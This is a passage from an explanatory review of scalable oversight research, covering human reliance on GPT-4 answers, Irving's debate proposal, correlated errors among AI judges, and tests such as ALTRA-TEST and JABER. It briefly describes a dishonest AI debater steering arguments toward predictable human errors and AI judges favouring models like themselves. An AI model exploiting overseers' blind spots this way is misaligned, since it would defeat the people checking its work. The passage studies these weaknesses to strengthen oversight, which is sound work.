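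In the main experiment, people had more time and could use other sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated how confident they were in each choice. They then read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and stated their confidence again. Half of them also received six research questions from the same model, meant to help them check its answer.

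The group with the research questions got 73% right and the other group got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so accepting its answer every time would have worked about as well as 20 minutes of research. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

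After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. This justifies more confidence only if they would probably have found a contradiction had the answer been wrong.

Suppose someone is 75% confident in an answer, and a search turns up a contradiction for half of all wrong answers and for no right ones. A person who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to 86%, and one who finds a contradiction should lower it to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 43%. In the experiment it rose, so participants were not correctly weighing what they found.

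Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, and the participants' comments support it, but everybody saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged the same web pages without it. GPT-4 may also have answered incorrectly on questions where easily found sources are misleading. The participants' research still helped somewhat, since confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

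The experiments tested simple methods on people without expert knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Their most useful suggestion is to compare any new method with simply showing people the model's own answer. Other researchers have found that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, works better than hearing from one AI adviser. But in those studies the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method helped human judges more than hearing from a leading AI model of the time that could argue for its own answer.

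### Assuming that people are wrong on few questions

In debate, two AI systems break a hard question down into smaller ones that a person can answer, so the method depends on human judgment. If people get some of those smaller questions wrong in a predictable way, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to limit the damage without knowing where the errors are, but it assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions.

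In Irving's version, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, on which he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, Bob can overturn her case. She can be sure of winning only if her case would survive any set of errors of that size, including the errors people actually make. The result assumes that both debaters can reason without limit, and Irving was unsure how much of it would hold for debaters that cannot.

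Bob could never list all the questions he has chosen. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Organisers could ask Cliff random questions to check that he does not reject more than he is allowed.

It is hard to say which set of questions ε should be measured over. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the million questions they normally encounter, or 10,000 questions. Trained debaters may ask very different questions. If every question in a debate came from those 10,000, people would be wrong every time, even though the assumption about ordinary questions would still be true. Researchers could instead measure ε over the questions that come up in debates, which they can collect by running trained debaters. But they would then have no particular reason to think people are rarely wrong about those questions,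 and Irving notes that the limit on ε is an assumption in either case.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare people's answers with. He also doubted that many true claims could survive Bob's changes. The questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could reject them all and stay within his limit. A small ε therefore does little to protect Alice if all her evidence concerns one narrow subject.

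Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. On some questions, researchers could get more accurate answers by giving a team of experts more time, and compare these with people's usual answers. To estimate ε from this comparison, they would also need to know which questions to sample, which Irving admitted is hard. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance for error at which debates still produce useful work, and people may make more errors than that. The comparison with experts is closer to a measurement, but it would miss any mistake that the experts also made.

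## Whether AI judges provide an independent check

An AI judge is a language model that scores the output of other models. Developers often combine judges from several companies, hoping that different models will make different mistakes. Such a panel provides an independent check only if the judges' errors are unrelated to one another and to people's errors. Judges whose other errors are unrelated may still all have learned the same misconception from human writing, and so share it with people.

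### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli tested nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, as judges on 1,000 items from a dataset called MNLI. Each item has two sentences, and the models labelled the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most popular label as correct. The sample included equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

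The judges were individually wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of observers, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

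Kohli simulated nine judges that made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones, but independently of one another. All nine were also less accurate on items that people disagreed about. The simulated judges' majority vote was right on 94% of items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's.

All nine real judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong answer, which the simulated judges would almost never have done. Every judge was also wrong on 22 more items, but they did not all choose the same wrong answer.

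Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. SNLI uses the same kind of question as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two answers to a request.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
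| Majority vote right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but an evaluator needs known answers to identify that judge.

Changing the instructions did little to make the judges more independent. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Using judges from different companies did not help much either. Their average correlation was 0.389, compared with 0.437 between OpenAI's two models, and the most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93, because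 the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

The models Kohli tested are no longer the strongest, so it matters whether models' errors become more or less alike as they improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the first set, compared with 13% by chance. In the second set, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

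Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reported the same trend using a version of kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracy as those two would agree. A value of zero means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

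Mistakes in the tests may explain part of this trend. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, they can account for at most 5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 20% for a model that scores 90%. As with the faulty FrontierMath problems, good models will tend to give the same answer to these questions and all be marked wrong. Neither set of results shows how much of the similarity arises this way.

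Similar errors also matter when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The resulting score differs from a model's true accuracy by

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

For example, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks a weaker model that gets 60 right. If the model correctly answers 5 of the 20 questions the judge got wrong and repeats the judge's wrong answer on another 9, its score will be 64, which is 4 points too high. If a stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge got wrong, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 5, its score will be 83, which is 7 points too low. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that judges typically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated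 more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues used a more realistic test, in which nine judges marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Some leaderboards leave the judge's own model out of the ranking to avoid favouritism, but this does not remove a preference for similar models.

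### Whether human raters are more independent

Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 5.79 independent ones on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. The same formula gives correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 between people's errors, well below those between the AI judges. Kohli suggests that the lack of independence is specific to AI.

This comparison favours people because the reference label is their own majority vote. On a question with two possible answers, at most half of the people can disagree with their majority, so their recorded error rate on any item cannot exceed 50%. The AI judges can all be wrong at once. If people's error rate averages *m* over the items and never exceeds one half, the correlation between two people's errors is at most

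(0.5 − m) / (1 − m)

With an average error rate of 20%, the limit is 0.375. The limit would be the same if everyone shared a misconception about a tenth of the items, because the majority vote would record the misconception as the truth.

Wrong reference labels also distort the correlation between AI judges. Suppose that two judges are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, but that the human majority is wrong on 5% of the questions. Measured against the majority, each judge is wrong 14% of the time, and both are wrong 5% of the time. The correlation between their recorded errors is then

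(0.05 − 0.14²) / (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.25

although their real errors are unrelated. If the judges instead shared the majority's mistakes, they would be marked right on those questions, and that part of their shared error would not appear in the correlation at all.

Mistakes by the human majority probably do not explain most of Kohli's result. The correlation was even higher on RewardBench, which does not take its reference answers from these votes. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. But Kohli's data cannot show how many errors the judges share with nearly everybody, because the reference labels count those errors as correct answers.

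### Comparing human and AI mistakes

In Kohli's data, most of the correlation between the judges' errors was unrelated to how much people disagreed about the items, at least by a rough measure. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by level of human disagreement, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items in each group. Shuffling preserved any correlation that came from differences between the groups and removed the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

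However, 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from the group with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer on the 51 items, so these were often mistakes that a large minority of people also made. Some may not have been mistakes, since on 22 of the items fewer than half of the people had chosen the label that Kohli counted as correct.

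Studies of image recognition also find that people and machines make different mistakes. Minghao Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that image classifiers more accurate than people still differed consistently from them in their errors, and that a simple way of combining people and machines did better than either alone. Such comparisons have to allow for human inattention, because random slips make people seem to share fewer difficulties than they do. George Alvarez and Talia Konkle corrected for this by estimating how close each decision was (its decision margin). Their correction greatly increased the measured agreement between people but only slightly increased the agreement between people and machines.

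This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI as a second method. But researchers can count a mistake only when the answer differs from their reference label, and the labels may contain the same mistakes that people and machines both make.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Evaluators who want to replace human raters with a model often check whether it agrees with them. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, turned this check into a statistical test. For each item, they draw three human labels at random and measure how well such labels agree across the dataset. They then replace one of the three with the model's label and measure agreement again. Repeating this with different samples of items shows how much the result varies by chance. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions,

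agreement with the model + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement) > human agreement

The middle term allows the model to increase disagreement by up to a tenth.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. In one simulation, every item had a tempting wrong label, and raters who made a mistake chose it half the time.

| Who had the bias | Less accurate models that passed | More accurate models that passed |
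|---|---|---|
| People and the model | 2% | 100% |
| Only people | 2% | 91% |

"Less accurate" and "more accurate" here are relative to the simulated people. The test rarely accepted a less accurate model in either case, but it rejected the more accurate models more often when they did not share the human bias.

The simulated bias was too weak to mislead a majority. Even the least accurate raters gave the right label at least half the time and divided their mistakes among several labels, so the most common answer in a large group would have been right on every item. Suppose instead that nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer on 20% of the items and the right answer on the rest. The humans then agree almost perfectly, so the test allows almost no increase in disagreement. A model that is right on every item fails, while a model that always gives the most common human answer passes despite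 being wrong on 20% of the items. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with human raters.

They also tried the test on pictures whose correct labels were known. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The average person was right on 94% of these pictures, so a majority vote should have corrected most human errors. The test would be less reliable on questions that mislead most people.

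### Asking again and asking someone else

When evaluators doubt a label, they can ask another judge to check it. Yang and colleagues analysed what happens when a shared bias affects every such check. For example, a rater may have preferred the longer of two answers, and the judges who check that choice may also favour length. Suppose that the log-odds of a judge approving a label are

- *w* if the label is correct and no bias is at work
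- −*w* + *d* if the label is wrong and a shared bias favours it

Here *w* measures how well the judge can tell right from wrong, and *d* measures the strength of the bias.

If *w* is 1.39, an unbiased judge approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If *d* is twice *w*, biased judges approve a wrong label that the bias favours 80% of the time, as often as unbiased judges approve a correct one. A standard method that assumes the checks are independent multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4 for each approval and divides them by 4 for each rejection. After 20 checks of the wrong label, with about 16 approvals and 4 rejections, the method raises even odds to about 17 million to one in the label's favour. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever *d* is greater than *w*, enough checks bring this method arbitrarily close to certainty that the wrong label is correct.

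Their own method, JABER, tracks the probability of each combination of a right or wrong label and an active or inactive bias. If the label starts out equally likely to be right or wrong, and there is a 5% chance of a bias with *d* equal to 2*w*, confidence settles at 95% however many checks follow. The same limit applies to unanimous observers when there is a 5% chance that they have all been misled. JABER may still give the wrong label the higher probability.

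Asking for a fresh label can then be more useful than asking for another opinion on the old one. In the example, a new judge with 80% accuracy and no preference for length would agree with the old label 80% of the time if that label was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. One answer from this judge would multiply or divide the odds that the old label is correct by 4. But if the new judge had the same accuracy and the same preference for length as the others, it would agree 80% of the time in both cases, and its answer would not change those odds. A fresh label therefore helps only when the bias, relative to the judge's accuracy, affects it differently than it affects the checks.

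JABER weighs the cost of each further step against the penalty for a wrong label. In simulations with one bias, it reduced the total cost by 4.65% on average compared with a simpler version that kept separate probabilities for the label and the bias. Yang and colleagues also tested it on 40 factual claims, giving the judges background information that was sometimes misleading. The standard method made one error, while JABER and a simple rule made none. The rule asked for a new label and sent the claim to a third model, DeepSeek, if the old and new labels differed. JABER had lower fees than that rule, but forty claims are too few to show a difference in accuracy. When the researchers reduced the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19% more than its simpler version.

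One of the claims was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The first label, "false", was correct, but the background information gave the date as 22 September. A judge checking the label relied on that information, as did the model that then replaced the label with a wrong one. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the new label was correct, which was too low to accept it, so it sent the claim to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which had not received the background information, looked up its own evidence and restored the correct label.

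### Combining votes that are not independent

Evaluators can try to combine a fixed set of votes more accurately. One standard method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and another gives more weight to judges who did well on questions with known answers. Kohli found that these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and independent ones. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

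Newer methods model the correlations between judges directly. An Ising model gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote alike, so that two nearly identical judges do not count as two independent ones. CARE, by Jitian Zhao and colleagues, tries to separate the quality of an answer from other features that sway several judges at once, such as its length. Kohli reports that CARE has reduced errors in combined verdicts by up to 25%, but doubts, without having tested it, that CARE could overcome correlations as widespread as those in the nine-judge panel.

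These methods are mainly for combining existing votes, while JABER is for deciding whether to seek more evidence and of what kind. None of them can identify a shared error from votes alone, so an evaluator still needs known answers or an assumption about how the bias works. The same is true of JABER, because its calculations depend on *w* and *d*. In a test on health questions, it underestimated the accuracy of new labels and left every question unresolved, although accepting the new labels would have cost less when they were cheap.

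### Whether human error is spread out and AI error centralised

One argument for keeping human reviewers in scientific peer review is that human errors are spread over many people, while AI errors are concentrated in a few models. If a thousand editors each rely on a different reviewer, one reviewer's blind spot affects a few papers, whereas a blind spot in a model they all use affects every paper.

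Kim and colleagues illustrated the risk with job applications. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, about 20% received none. This does not show that human recruiters would do better, because the comparison was with random rankings. The exclusions are also not necessarily all mistakes, since 20 firms that ranked applicants perfectly by the same standard would all have interviewed the same quarter and excluded the other 75%.

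The argument is sound for individual errors, such as one reviewer's dislike of a method, but it fails for errors that come from human senses or from concepts that everyone shares. Ornithologists worked in many countries and for many institutions, but none could see ultraviolet light, so replacing one with another did not remove the error. Such an error is more centralised than an error in any one AI model, since an evaluator can switch to another model. Kohli's lower correlations for people cannot support the argument here either, because they are calculated by treating whatever most people believe as true.

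A centralised error may also be easier to correct once someone finds it. A company can retrain one model and change every later verdict, whereas people have to learn about a common misconception one by one. But when a thousand verdicts are identical, there is no disagreement to draw attention to the error.

### When an AI judge adds information

When a group of people agree on an answer, an AI judge's approval is evidence for it only if the judge approves more often when people are right than when they are all misled. Yang and colleagues found almost no such difference on the deliberately misleading questions in LLMBar, a dataset that compares AI judgments with human preferences. Further AI judgments supported correct first choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates was about 1.004, so even a hundred approvals, treated as independent, would have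 multiplied the odds that a choice was correct by only about 1.5. The first choices came from AI, but evaluators can measure the same ratio for human answers.

To do so, they need questions that most people get wrong and whose answers they know from a measurement, a proof or a later outcome. They also need questions that most people get right. Suppose two judges produce these results.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
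|---|---|---|
| Approves people's answers when they are right | 95% | 85% |
| Approves people's answers when they are wrong | 90% | 30% |
| Ratio | 1.06 | 2.8 |
| Confidence after approval, starting from 95% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

Judge A agrees with people more often and would score higher on a test such as ALTRA-TEST if most people were right on most questions. Judge B makes more mistakes on questions that people get right, but its approval is much stronger evidence that people have not all been misled.

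These results would apply only to misconceptions like those in the test. Well-known misconceptions are the easiest to collect, and a language model's training data probably includes corrections of them. The model may so reliably reject these and still share a misconception that nobody has yet corrected in writing. This risk is smaller when the judge has evidence that the human raters did not have, for instance when it can run a program instead of only reading the code.
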